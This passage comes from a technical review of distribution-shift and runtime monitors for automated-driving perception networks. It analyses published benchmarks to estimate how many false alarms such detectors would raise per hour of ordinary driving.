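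A car whose detector flags 65% of frames on wet roads would be in alarm almost continuously until the road dried. Checking whether these alarms were false would require running the perception network on the same images and comparing its errors with those on clear-weather images. The benchmark doesn't include this comparison for ACDC. Many of the alarms on light computed fog may also have been false, because the detector flagged 64% of those images and the network might have handled most of them.

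Lost and Found contains images of real obstacles on German streets, recorded in conditions similar to those of Cityscapes, and the detector flagged 84% of them. The benchmark has no obstacle-free images from the same recordings for comparison. The 84% would be impressive if the detector flagged hardly any images of those streets without obstacles. If it flagged 60% of them, most of its success would come from something other than the obstacles, and it would also produce false alarms on ordinary roads.

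Keser and colleagues measured the detector's speed on a data-center graphics card at about 16 full-size images a second with Swin-B and 63 with CLIP's smallest networks. Swin-B is therefore fast enough for one camera at ten frames a second but not for six. They suggest shrinking the images or checking only every $n$th frame. Skipping frames lowers the count of flagged frames without removing the long alarms, so the formula for alarms per hour has to use the detector's frame rate, not the camera's.

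### Scores taken from the perception network itself

The flow reads a separate image network, so its results are weak evidence about a detector that reads the perception network's own activations. For comparison, Keser and colleagues ran seven older methods inside a segmentation network (DeepLabV3+, trained on Cityscapes), which assigns a class to every pixel. The table below gives the share of shifted images that each method missed, again at the threshold that flags 5% of familiar images.

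| Method | Lost and Found | Inserted objects | Dense computed fog | Computed rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 43% | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 78% | 91% | 88% | 94% |
| MaxLogit | 60% | 95% | 95% | 97% |
| Entropy | 88% | 86% | 90% | 86% |
| Energy | 97% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| ODIN | 94% | 95% | 93% | 97% |
| DICE | 94% | 91% | 92% | 80% |

A method that scored images at random would miss 95%. Energy, entropy and MaxLogit all use the logits, the raw values the network's last layer gives each class, and they do hardly better than chance, except for MaxLogit on Lost and Found. Energy does slightly worse than chance. It flags 5% of the dry images and 1% of the rainy ones, so an alarm from it would be weak evidence of a clean lens. Keser and colleagues suggest that small, local oddities barely change the logits, but this doesn't explain the misses on fog and rain, which alter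 the whole picture.

GradNorm scores an image by the size of the gradients it produces in the network. It missed 6% of the images with synthetic fog and 94% of those with inserted objects. Keser and colleagues attribute this difference to GradNorm's sensitivity to changes across the whole image, since an inserted object changes only part of it. Tests on synthetic weather alone would have overstated how well GradNorm detects shifts.

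The nearest-neighbour method is the closest to an activation-based shift detector in the strict sense, since it measures how far an image's activations lie from the reference set. It missed 78% to 94% of the shifted images. With rain its AUROC was 0.42, which means that rainy images tended to lie closer to the reference set than dry ones. Yatbaz and colleagues' nearest-neighbour detector also performed poorly on lidar data, as described above. These two results don't rule out the approach, since its performance depends on the layer, the pooling over the image and the number of neighbours. Most of these methods had earlier performed well on images with one label each, and a street scene is harder to reduce to one score.

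With a score near chance in the table, such as energy, catching 95% of the rainy images would mean falsely flagging roughly 95% of the dry ones.

### Filtering images from Indian roads

One experiment in the benchmark connects the score to the perception network's errors. Keser and colleagues tested three Cityscapes-trained segmentation networks on the Indian Driving Dataset. They ranked the images by density under the Swin-B flow and kept the 75%, 50% or 25% most like Cityscapes. They measured performance by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the area where prediction and label agree by the area that either covers, for each class, and averages the results over the classes.

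Keeping only the top quarter raised mIoU from 43.58% to 49.38% for the ResNet-50 network, from 45.85% to 50.52% for ResNet-101, and from 34.22% to 38.36% for the smaller MobileNetV3. Stricter filtering improved mIoU at every step, so the score carries information about the segmentation network's errors, even though the detector does not use that network's internals.

The results for the kept images also allow a rough estimate for the discarded ones. If mIoU were an ordinary mean over images, the four quarters would score as follows.

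| Images, by likeness to Cityscapes | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most alike quarter | 49% | 51% | 38% |
| Second quarter | 44% | 46% | 35% |
| Third quarter | 40% | 44% | 33% |
| Least alike quarter | 40% | 43% | 31% |

The true values will differ somewhat, because mIoU pools the pixels of each class before averaging, and a rare class can change the result substantially. But the discarded images were clearly harder for the network, by roughly eight points for ResNet-50, though it still labeled a good part of each one correctly. In the lower half, the ranking barely separates the two quarters.

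Whether the filter rejected good images depends on the minimum score an engineer would accept. Networks of this kind score about 80% on Cityscapes. If the minimum were 60%, all four quarters would fall short on average, and flagging nearly every Indian image would be justified. If it were 45%, the first quarter would be acceptable for ResNet-50 and the second would fall just short. Keser and colleagues set no minimum, so false alarms can't be counted from this experiment.

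The filtering experiment uses the same detector as the earlier table, but with a much looser threshold, because it keeps a fixed share of images. At the table's threshold, which passes 95% of Cityscapes images, the detector flags every Indian image. A car using that threshold on Indian roads would raise alarms constantly, including on the quarter of images that the network handled best.

The gain in mIoU includes no penalty for discarding images. Keser and colleagues acknowledge that removing images is like handing over, without any loss, to a completely reliable backup driver. Under that assumption false alarms carry no penalty, and the best filter would keep only a single, very typical image.

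### Generated weather and adversarial attacks

A benchmark presented at a software-testing conference in April 2026 compares nine detectors on simulated and real driving images. The detectors belong to four families: some reconstruct the image and score the error, some estimate a density, some measure a distance, and some use generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that another can't distinguish from real ones. An automatic pipeline creates the shifted images by applying three weather transformations and four kinds of adversarial attack to the driving images.

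Distance-based detectors did best overall and were the most consistent, with density-based ones close behind. The other two families' results varied more between shifts. The strong results for distance-based detectors appear to conflict with the nearest-neighbour results on the Cityscapes segmentation network, but the two tests use different networks and shifts, and the test of the nine detectors did not include inserted objects. The ranking is only a reason to try a distance-based detector first.

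Because all the shifts are synthetic, the benchmark can't show how its detectors behave under a low sun or on a repainted road. Its measures are also of little use for estimating false-alarm rates. It reports two threshold-free measures and the F1 score at five thresholds. F1 combines the share of shifted images caught with the share of flags that are correct, and the second share depends on how common shifted images are in the test. For example, a detector that catches 95% of shifted images and flags 5% of familiar ones would have an F1 of 0.95 in a test with equal numbers of both. On a road where one frame in 1,000 is shifted, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct and its F1 would be about 0.04.

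### Object patches against everyday photographs

Earlier work often tested classifiers for single objects instead of whole scenes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020) used labelled road users cropped from two driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, as familiar data and everyday photographs from ImageNet as shifted data. Their detector compares the classifier's last-layer values with the mean for the predicted class, using either the angle between them or the Mahalanobis distance. They also trained the classifier with artificial examples from a generative network to make it less confident about objects near the border between classes.

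The angle worked best in most comparisons. With the special training, the detector sorted 89.61% of the KITTI test images correctly, compared with 84.61% for the classifier's own confidence. On nuScenes the two were nearly equal, at 87.13% and 87.40%. These accuracies are for the best possible threshold, chosen with the correct labels, and they count misses and false alarms together.

Because accuracy combines false alarms with missed detections, it could hide a high false positive rate. Three different scores in the KITTI test have an accuracy of exactly 84.61%, which would happen if ImageNet supplied 84.61% of the test images and the best threshold for those scores flagged everything. This explanation is a guess, because another score has an accuracy of 51.98%, and the best threshold should never do worse than flagging everything. If the guess is right, the false positive rate behind the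 89.61% accuracy could be anything from zero to about two-thirds of all road users.

Nitsch and colleagues also note that the ImageNet photographs may include cars, which they couldn't remove because that test set has no labels. The test counts a miss when a detector accepts such a car as familiar, even though accepting it is sensible. In one of their examples, the detector accepted a car that was absent from nuScenes but looked like the cars in it. The same behavior would be desirable for the new car model among the six alarms discussed earlier. The detector also flagged a Viennese horse-drawn carriage that had been accepted as familiar based on the classifier's confidence. Three such pictures illustrate the idea but don't show how often a detector handles ordinary new cars correctly.

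False-alarm rates are also higher per frame than per object. If a detector falsely flagged 1% of road users independently, a frame with 30 of them would contain at least one false flag 26% of the time. Errors on the same object in successive frames are correlated, so there would be fewer, longer alarms than if the errors were independent across frames, but a seemingly low per-object rate can still keep a car's alarm on for much of a busy street.

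### Rejecting pixels outside Cityscapes

The most informative test of unnecessary rejections scores individual pixels. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) used three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes: PSPNet and two versions of DeepLabV3+, one built on MobileNetV2 and one on ResNet-101. For each pixel, each network outputs 19 numbers, one per class. They fitted a Gaussian for each class to the outputs for correctly classified training pixels, up to a million per class, and scored each new pixel by its Mahalanobis distance to the Gaussian of its predicted class. Rejecting pixels beyond a threshold lowers both the risk, which they define as one minus the IoU of the remaining pixels, and the coverage, the share of labelled pixels kept.

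A hypothetical safety requirement would limit the risk to 15% and keep at least half of the pixels. The table gives the IoU before any pixels are rejected and the share of pixels kept once rejection has lowered the risk to 15%.

| Test images | PSPNet: IoU | Kept | MobileNetV2: IoU | Kept | ResNet-101: IoU | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 82% | 99% | 80% | 98% | 81% | 99% |
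| KITTI-360 validation (Karlsruhe) | 73% | 86% | 71% | 46% | 75% | 93% |
| A2D2 (south-east Germany) | 59% | 0.3% | 53% | 0.01% | 69% | 43% |
| BDD100K, United States | 47% | 0.1% | 48% | 0.1% | 57% | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 45% | 0.2% | 42% | 0.01% | 57% | 0.1% |

On the American images, the networks' IoU was 23 to 36 points lower than on Cityscapes, and they had to reject nearly all pixels to meet the requirement. The share of pixels kept can be very sensitive to the risk limit. With ResNet-101 on A2D2, raising the limit from 15% to 15.24% increases the share kept from 43% to half. On BDD100K, the same network would need a limit of 28.59% to keep half.

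Henriksson and colleagues chose the threshold for each image from 60 candidate values, which requires the labels. They say this is infeasible in a running vehicle and shows the method's best performance. With one threshold fixed in advance, the detector would presumably reject more correctly classified pixels or accept more misclassified ones.

The network had classified many of the rejected pixels correctly. If the IoU counted all pixels together, an IoU of 57% would mean that about 73% of pixels were correct, since each wrong pixel counts once against the predicted class and once against the true one. Keeping only 0.6% of the pixels would then mean rejecting roughly seven correct pixels for every three wrong ones. The same calculation for ResNet-101 on A2D2 also gives about seven correct pixels in ten. Segmentation benchmarks usually average IoU over classes, which gives small and difficult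 classes as much weight as road and sky, so the share of correct pixels was probably higher still.

On several of the test sets, PSPNet's risk rose as the threshold became stricter, which means that the detector was more likely to remove correct pixels than wrong ones. The distance was least reliable on the images where the network most needed checking. The AUC, which Henriksson and colleagues use to measure how well the distance separates correct pixels from wrong ones, was 0.89 for PSPNet on the Cityscapes validation images and 0.63 on the American ones.

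Most of these rejections were false when judged pixel by pixel. But the labelling rule given earlier also takes into account how the network performs in the same condition. The network's risk on American streets is 43%, far over a 15% limit, so alarms are justified throughout the drive, even on frames it gets right. An engineer who had specified the system for German cities would also put those streets outside the ODD.

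Part of the measured error may come from how the datasets are labelled, which would weaken the verdict. Henriksson and colleagues found that A2D2 splits some broad classes into finer ones, separating "drivable cobblestone" from normal street, for example, and they didn't merge them. A network that calls cobbles "road" could then be marked wrong for a prediction that any driver would accept. If so, the true risk on A2D2 was lower than measured, the network may have been fit for those roads, and the rejections there look more like false alarms. Results were much better on KITTI-360, which follows the labelling style of Cityscapes and was also recorded in Germany.

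BDD100K's labels fully match those of Cityscapes, so they don't explain the low IoU on BDD100K. Its cameras differ, however, and not all of them face straight ahead. An alarm is justified when an odd camera angle makes the network fail, but a car maker mounts its cameras in one place. The rejections on BDD100K are therefore weak evidence of how often the detector would flag ordinary streets seen through a camera mounted as in the training data. Henriksson and colleagues call the comparison unfair to the networks, since each was trained on a single dataset, and suggest retraining on a mixture of datasets.

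### Turning these figures into alarms per hour

None of these studies measured how long flags last from frame to frame, so an engineer can't use their figures in the formula for alarms per hour. Pixel-level figures also require a rule for when a frame counts as flagged. With about 1% of pixels rejected on Cityscapes, a full-size image has up to 20,000 rejected pixels, so a detector that flagged a frame for any rejected pixel would flag almost every frame. A detector that required a tenth of the image to be rejected might flag very few.

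| Test | What it can tell about alarms per hour | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Keser and colleagues, whole images | At the published threshold, about 1,800 flagged frames an hour at ten frames a second, if new driving resembles the familiar test images | How long alarms last, the rate at a stricter threshold, and whether flags on wet roads or light fog are false |
| Keser and colleagues, filtering of Indian images | That frames with a low density tend to have worse output | The share of good frames discarded, because there is no limit for "good" |
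| Benchmark of nine detectors (2026) | Which families of detector to try first | How any of them behaves on natural variation, and the share of its alarms that would be correct on the road |
| Nitsch and colleagues, single objects | That the angle to the class mean separates road users from everyday photographs better than the classifier's confidence on KITTI | The false-flag rate per object, and so any rate per frame or hour |
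| Henriksson and colleagues, single pixels | That a distance detector can reject mostly correct output when the camera or the labels change | Any frame or alarm rate, because the threshold differs by image and no rule turns pixels into alarms |

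## What trials on continuous driving report

Engineers can time a detector's alarms when they run it on a moving vehicle or an unbroken recording, but not on still images. Yet even the trials closest to ordinary driving mostly publish only the share of frames flagged or a threshold-free measure. At ten frames a second, multiplying the share by 36,000 gives the flagged frames per hour. This is an upper limit on alarms per hour, because every alarm contains at least one flagged frame.

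### Traffic signs and the car in front

An early test, now mainly of historical interest, covered one component of a driving system. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, recorded whether each unit in a layer near the network's output was on (above zero) or off, which turned each picture into a string of ones and zeros. For each class, their monitor stores the strings of all training pictures that the network classified correctly. It flags a new picture if its string is not stored for the class the network chose. To make the monitor less sensitive, the engineer can also accept strings that differ from a stored one in at most $\gamma$ places. For example, if 001 is stored and $\gamma = 1$, the monitor also accepts 101, 011 and 000.

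The test used a network that sorts German traffic signs into 43 classes and misclassifies 3.27% of validation pictures. The monitor covered only the stop sign class and used only the 21 of 84 units with the most influence on the output. The published percentages match whole numbers of pictures out of 240, so the test was probably limited to pictures that the network classified as stop signs. The counts below are reconstructed on that assumption.

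| Differences allowed ($\gamma$) | Pictures flagged, of 240 | Network was wrong | Network was right | Correct pictures flagged per hour at ten a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 (32.92%) | 8 | 71 | 10,650 |
| 1 | 36 (15.0%) | 7 | 29 | 4,350 |
| 2 | 17 (7.08%) | 7 | 10 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 11 (4.58%) | 6 | 5 | 750 |

Allowing three differences cut the false flags from 71 to five and missed only two of the eight errors that the strictest setting caught. With three differences allowed, the monitor flagged 4.58% of the pictures, and the network had misread 54.54% of those. About 2.1% of all pictures were therefore flagged although the network had read them correctly. Because that rate rests on only five pictures, its 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.8%, or roughly 250 to 1,700 falsely flagged frames an hour. Cheng and colleagues also used validation pictures to decide how far to raise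 $\gamma$, which tends to make the result look better than it would on new data.

The hourly figures apply only if a stop sign is always in view. If a car passes 20 stop signs an hour and each is in view for three seconds, the network processes 600 images of them, and the monitor wrongly flags about a dozen.

The same paper describes a component that does run continuously, in a system for automated motorway driving. Separate parts of the system find vehicles and lanes, and a small network then selects the vehicle in front or indicates that there is none. Cheng and colleagues applied their monitor to this network but published no results for it. They expected the technique to carry over to networks that find objects in whole images, a problem that Hashemi, Křetínskỳ and colleagues (2022) took up in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*.

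### Small changes of light on a race track

The trial closest to a shift detector on a working vehicle took place on a laboratory race track. Cheng trained a network to turn camera images into waypoints for the vehicle to follow, and monitored its activations. The monitor raised many alarms while the vehicle was inside its operational design domain and nothing unusual was happening. Cheng put this down to the limited training data and to random influences such as tiny changes in light during the day. The data were good enough to train the network but didn't cover the full range of ordinary activations, and widening the monitor's ranges with validation data didn't solve the problem.

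Cheng gives 1%, or 360 flagged frames an hour, as an example of an unacceptable false-alarm rate for automated driving. The best standard monitor flagged 0.62% of frames inside the ODD, or about 223 an hour, and a substantially higher share in darkness, at a construction site and with ice on the track. A second monitor, built to tolerate small perturbations, flagged 0.125%, or 45 an hour, and detected the three unusual conditions about as well.

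Cheng doesn't state how many frames or hours the test covered. The two rates would match five flagged frames in 800 for the first monitor and one in 800 for the second, which is 80 seconds of recording at ten frames a second. They would match a larger test with the same proportions equally well. If the test had only 800 frames, the second monitor's true rate could be as high as 0.7%, above the first monitor's measured rate.

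Even 45 flagged frames an hour is a lot for a warning that a driver hears. That rate would meet the starting limit of one tone in eight hours only if the flags came in runs of 360 frames, or 36 seconds. If they came singly, the driver would hear 45 tones an hour.

These alarms are false by the ODD standard. Cheng doesn't report whether the waypoints were good enough on the flagged frames, so some of them might be justified by the output standard.

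### How the perturbation-tolerant monitor works

Where the standard min-max monitor stores each unit's lowest and highest activation, the second monitor stores the lowest and highest values that the unit could have taken if every training frame had been slightly different. To build it, an engineer takes these steps:

1. Choose the layer to monitor, an earlier layer where the disturbance enters, and a size $\Delta$ for the disturbance. The earlier layer can be the image itself.
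2. Run a training frame through the network up to the earlier layer, and replace each value $v$ there with the range from $v - \Delta$ to $v + \Delta$.
3. Pass these ranges through the remaining layers, up to the monitored one, always keeping the worst case at both ends. The result is a lower and an upper bound for each monitored unit.
4. Repeat this for all training frames. For each unit, store the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound.

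In operation the monitor works exactly like the standard one, so the extra computation all takes place beforehand.

For the third step, suppose that a unit receives ranges $[l_i, u_i]$ from the layer before it, with weights $w_i$ and a constant $b$. Its own range, before the non-linear function, is

$$l = b + \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i l_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i u_i, \qquad u = b + \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i u_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i l_i.$$

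A unit's activation is lowest when inputs with positive weights are at their lowest values and inputs with negative weights are at their highest. For example, a unit that computes $3a - 2b' + 1$ has an activation of 5 when $a = 2$ and $b' = 1$. If each input can vary by $\Delta = 0.1$ in either direction, the lowest possible activation is $3 \times 1.9 - 2 \times 1.1 + 1 = 4.5$, and the highest is 5.5.

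The margin for this unit is thus ±0.5. The method gives wider margins to units that react more strongly to small disturbances, rather than adding the same margin $\delta$ to every range. A unit with smaller weights would get a narrower margin.

Cheng proves that if this monitor flags a frame, every training frame differs from it by more than $\Delta$ on at least one unit of the earlier layer, so slightly dimming a training scene can't trigger the monitor, provided that no pixel changes by more than $\Delta$. But when a car moves forward a metre, the edge of a white line covers pixels that were dark asphalt, and those pixels change by far more than any small $\Delta$. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover ordinary new views of the road, and a false-alarm rate for them has to come from a test.

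The method also works with on-off patterns like those in the 2018 monitor. If a unit's range includes both on and off, the newer monitor accepts either. Raising $\gamma$ in the 2018 monitor lets any unit flip, including one that no small disturbance could switch, whereas the newer method lets only units near their switching point flip.

Its weakness is that the worst-case ranges grow looser with each layer. Suppose a second unit computes $3a - 2b'$, with a range of 3.5 to 4.5. A unit in the next layer that subtracts the second from the first always gets exactly 1, because the two rise and fall together. The range calculation treats them as independent and returns 0 to 2. Over several layers, the stored ranges can become so wide that hardly any frame falls outside them.

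Cheng found that some monitors with no false positives raised few warnings. Loose ranges would explain this, but Cheng does not determine the cause. A builder who tunes a monitor only for a low false-alarm rate can end up with one that never goes off, so reports should always give that rate alongside the share of unusual conditions detected at the same setting.

### Monitors that predict an object detector's errors

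More recent work with driving data often trains a monitor on labelled errors to learn which activations accompany mistakes. Such a monitor predicts errors rather than detecting shift, but it uses the same activations and can raise the same false alarms.

Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, monitored two object detectors, Faster R-CNN and DETR, that find vehicles and people in camera images. Their monitor averages the activations of four layers over the image, and a small attention network learns how much weight to give each layer. They tested it on single frames from KITTI and BDD100K, both recorded on ordinary roads. A frame counted as an error if the detector missed any labelled vehicle or person, however far away.

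They report the AUROC, the F1 score and the share of error frames missed, but no false-alarm rate. The published figures still set a floor under it. The AUROC is the chance that a random error frame scores higher than a random error-free one. That must happen whenever the error frame is above the threshold and the error-free frame is below it, so

$$\text{AUROC} \ge \text{TPR} \times (1 - \text{FPR}), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \text{FPR} \ge 1 - \frac{\text{AUROC}}{\text{TPR}}.$$

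Error frames are the positive class here. The lower bound on the FPR is conservative. The curve of TPR against FPR is usually concave, and in that case the FPR is at least $1 + \text{TPR} - 2 \times \text{AUROC}$. The table gives both bounds.

| Data and network | Error frames caught | AUROC | Error-free frames flagged, at least | The same, for a curve without dents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 79% | 0.91 | No floor | No floor |
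| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 80% | 0.84 | No floor | 12% |
| BDD100K, DETR | 87% | 0.80 | 7% | 26% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 97% | 0.72 | 26% | 54% |

In the last row the monitor misses only 3% of the error frames, which Keser and Knoll present as a strength. At ten frames a second, that monitor would flag at least 9,400 frames, and probably more than 19,000, in an hour in which Faster R-CNN missed nothing. The floors are lowest on KITTI, where the monitor also misses a fifth of the errors. None of these rates is close to usable for a warning or a handover.

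Some false flags may come from mistakes in the labels. Keser and Knoll show two such flags, one on a frame with unlabelled distant vehicles and one on a frame with an unlabelled bicycle. They suggest that the monitor had detected a gap in perception. But the network had detected the unlabelled objects in both frames, so by the output standard the flags were unnecessary unless the network had missed something else.

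The choice of layer affects these results and depends on the data. For Faster R-CNN, the attention network gave half of its weight to the second of the four layers on KITTI and two-thirds to the third on BDD100K. Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) found in *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* that, with lidar data, earlier layers revealed errors better but required more computation.

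The tests of lidar monitors in *TRIM* come closer to continuous driving, because the nuScenes validation data consist of 20-second scenes and the best monitor used a short history of frames. That monitor flagged 23.9% of error-free frames while catching half of the error frames. At ten frames a second, this would be about 8,600 flagged frames in an error-free hour. The test ran at two frames a second, so the conversion assumes that the share would stay the same at the higher rate.

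### Shifts in how other road users move

A shift detector can also monitor the part of a driving system that predicts where other road users will go. In *Forecasting the Past*, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) split the last five seconds of a vehicle's recorded path in half and trained a small network to forecast the second half from the first. The size of the forecasting error was barely better than chance as a score, with an AUROC of 51%. The gradient of the error, which measures how strongly the activations entering the last layer would have to change to correct the forecast, worked better.

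The test used Shifts, a set of recorded ten-second traffic scenes. The test scenes included cities and kinds of precipitation that were missing from the training data. The method's AUROC was 71.0%, against 56.8% for the best earlier method. By the same inequality, a threshold that caught 95% of the shifted scenes would flag at least 25% of the familiar ones, or at least 53% if the ROC curve is concave.

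The 36,804 test scenes add up to about 102 hours if none overlap. Only the familiar scenes count towards a false-alarm rate, so even if none of them set off the detector, the test could not show a rate as low as one false alarm in 34 hours. The AUROC compares individual scenes and does not take the hours into account. The labels also follow the familiarity standard, so an alarm in a new city counts as correct even where the network predicts the traffic well.

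### Tests of detectors with a guaranteed false-alarm rate

Some detectors come with a mathematical limit on false alarms. In conformal anomaly detection, the engineer sets aside $n$ familiar frames for calibration and gives each a score. A new frame with score $s$ then gets the value

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration frames that score at least } s}{n + 1},$$

and the detector flags it if $p$ is below a chosen limit $\varepsilon$. If the new frame and the calibration frames are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance of flagging a familiar frame is at most $\varepsilon$. Successive frames of a recording are not independent of each other, but there are ways of combining their $p$-values over a sliding window that keep the limit for each window.

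Researchers tested a shift detector on a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. The detector compares camera images with stored images and doesn't use activations. It raised no alarms in 26 ordinary test runs. If those runs lasted about six seconds each, like the training runs, they totaled 2.6 minutes, and by the $3/T$ bound the true rate could be almost 70 false alarms an hour.

Another test of the detector used lidar data from a small racing car, in 236 runs of about 410 scans each. The detector predicted up to 75% of the crashes, with a false-positive rate of about 18%. That rate is compatible with the limit of 0.05% of windows used in the published results. A run of 410 scans contains almost 400 windows of 20 scans, and at 0.05% each, those windows allow a false alarm in up to a fifth of ordinary runs.

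A detector with a guaranteed low false-alarm rate per window can still raise many false alarms over a drive. At ten windows a second, a rate of 0.05% allows 18 falsely flagged windows an hour. The guarantee also stops holding when the season changes, for example if the threshold was set on July frames.

### Comparing one week of road tests with the next

Lu and colleagues used much more driving data, but tested whether whole batches of recordings differed from one another. Their data come from road tests of self-driving cars and include about 177,000 segments of 10 to 15 seconds in which another vehicle cuts in. One network condenses each segment into 64 numbers, and a second network, the classifier, predicts which of two batches the segment came from. If the classifier's accuracy on unseen segments is no better than 50%, the test has detected no difference between the batches.

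The classifier identified the correct week in 53.3% of cases when the driving software and region were the same. It distinguished between two regions in the same week with 66.5% accuracy. To find out what had changed from week to week, Lu and colleagues looked for groups of similar segments that came mostly from one week. One group consisted of U-turns, which were more common in the second week because the test route had changed. Another showed large vehicles cutting in, which happened more often in the first week. A third showed test cars repeatedly slowing down at temporary roadworks.

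These are real changes in the driving, but they hardly affected how well it went. The share of segments with an uncomfortable ride was 6.24% in one week and 6.08% in the other. By the driving standard, an alarm about the new week would probably have been false, even though the statistical test correctly detected a difference.

A weekly test can find such a difference because it pools many segments. Distinguishing the classifier's 53.3% accuracy from chance takes about 900 test segments, or about three hours of cut-ins alone. Its label for a single segment is almost useless, because it labels segments from the new week as new only 6.7 percentage points more often than segments from the old week. As an alarm in a car, it would go off nearly as often on the old week's driving as on the new week's.

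Given the same 6.7-point gap, a fixed threshold that flags 1% of segments in one week could flag up to 7.7% in the next if it reacted to exactly the features that changed. The true limit may be higher, because a better classifier might find a larger difference. At ten frames a second, 6.7 points would be about 2,400 extra flagged frames an hour. The gap between regions is 33 points, so a team that sets a threshold in one city should measure the rate again in the next.

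These numbers don't carry over directly to a camera-based detector, because the network that condenses the segments takes as input the road layout and the logged positions, sizes and speeds of road users, not images. A wet road or a low sun could greatly change a perception network's activations with little effect on the 64 numbers, while a new U-turn on the test route could change the 64 numbers much more than the activations.

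## Why detectors alarm on ordinary variation

Four things can make a detector flag driving that its perception network handles well. Its reference set may contain too few independent drives. Its distance measure may magnify changes along activation directions that hardly varied during training. Its designers may have chosen it using a test that favors sensitivity to overall appearance. Or the road may have changed since they set the threshold. An engineer needs to know the cause, because recording more drives helps when the reference set has too few but does little for a badly chosen detector.

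### Too few independent drives

Suppose that a unit took $n$ values in the reference set, and that a new value comes from the same distribution, independently of the others. Each of the $n + 1$ values is equally likely to be the largest, so the new one exceeds the old maximum with probability $1/(n+1)$. The same holds for the minimum. The new value therefore falls outside the stored range with probability

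$$P = \frac{2}{n+1},$$

whatever the shape of the distribution.

A min-max monitor flags a frame if any unit's activation falls outside its range in the reference data. With 10,000 reference frames and no change in driving conditions, the chance of this is 0.02% for one unit. But a layer may have 512 units. If they vary independently, the monitor flags 9.7% of new frames, or about 3,500 an hour at ten frames a second.

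Real recordings are worse, because 10,000 successive frames cover only 17 minutes. Suppose instead that the reference set comes from 200 drives of similar length. For each unit, a new drive has a 1/201 chance of exceeding the highest value in the reference set, and the same chance of falling below the lowest. With 512 units and two bounds per unit, a new drive crosses about five bounds on average (1,024/201). This average holds however similar the frames within a drive are, and whether or not the units vary together.

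Many units can't go below zero. If such a unit reached zero somewhere in the reference set, a new drive can push it past only its upper bound, which halves the figures.

| Drives in the reference set | Bounds a new drive crosses, on average | The same, if every minimum is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 10 |
| 200 | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 8,200 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The share of drives that contain an alarm depends on how correlated the units are. With 200 reference drives and independent units, 99% of new drives would cross at least one bound. If all the units crossed their bounds in the same drives, only 1% of drives would contain a crossing. Real layers lie somewhere in between. For independent units and one-hour drives, meeting the starting limit of one false alarm in eight hours would take about 8,200 hours of reference driving, and BDD100K has 1,100.

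Monitors that store combinations of units need still more data. Cheng also describes a monitor that uses two bits to record which of four intervals each unit's value falls in. With 20 units, there are about a trillion possible patterns, compared with about a million if the monitor records only whether each unit is on or off. Ten thousand reference frames can supply at most 10,000 patterns.

The distance detector suffers in a different way. Suppose that it reads $d = 50$ units and that the frames within each of $n = 200$ drives are so alike that a drive contributes only one independent list of activations. If activations are Gaussian, a new familiar frame has an average squared distance of

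$$\frac{d\,(n^2-1)}{n\,(n-d-2)} = 67.6,$$

while the reference frames average 49.75. The 95% limit for 50 dimensions is 67.5, so the detector would flag nearly half of new familiar frames instead of 5%. Setting the threshold on separate drives corrects for this.

An engineer can check whether false alarms come from having too few reference drives by building a min-max monitor on a quarter, half and then all of them, and testing each version on the same held-out drives. If they do, the number of crossed bounds roughly halves each time the number of drives doubles, but barely changes when more frames from the same drives are added. The units that cross their bounds also differ from one drive to the next, and most cross them only slightly.

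### Directions that barely varied in training

The distance detector divides by variance, so it reacts most strongly where familiar activations varied least. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, write the squared distance as

$$D^2 = \sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i},$$

where $y_i$ is the frame's deviation from the mean along the $i$th principal component and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of familiar frames along it. The principal components are perpendicular directions, sorted from the one with the most variance to the one with the least.

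In a detector with ten dimensions, familiar frames have an average squared distance of 10, and the 95% limit is 18.3. A shift of 0.5 along a direction with variance 1 adds only 0.25. The same shift along a direction with variance 0.01 adds 25, which is enough to flag the frame by itself. Makers of industrial monitors rely on this property. *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024) notes that the distance grows more steeply when a reading moves outside the directions in which a process normally varies. In a factory, such a reading often means that a machine is failing, but in driving data it may come from an ordinary change, such as a supplier replacing the windscreen.

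A direction can have a small variance because the network learned to ignore what it encodes, or because the recordings never varied in that respect. If every reference drive used one camera in one summer, the directions that encode colour balance will look almost constant. A small reference set makes this worse. If each of 200 drives contributed one independent list of 512 activations, the estimated variance would be exactly zero in at least 313 directions, and the formula would divide by zero. Frames within a drive differ slightly, so these variances are tiny rather than zero.

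Kamoi and Kobayashi tested how much the small-variance directions contribute. They used the same kind of test as Lee and colleagues, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the shifted data. The network's last layer before the output has 512 units, and the first nine principal components explain about 70% of the variance.

| Components used | Pictures classified correctly | AUROC for detecting house numbers |
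|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 93.92% |
| First 9 | 94.1% | 88.09% |
| Components 10 to 512 | 20.5% | 94.05% |

The components that account for nearly all of the detector's performance give a classification accuracy close to the 10% expected from guessing. A version of the detector with one mean for all classes, which suits driving frames better, had nearly the same AUROC. The detector can therefore give a frame a very high anomaly score because of a change in components that the classifier barely uses.

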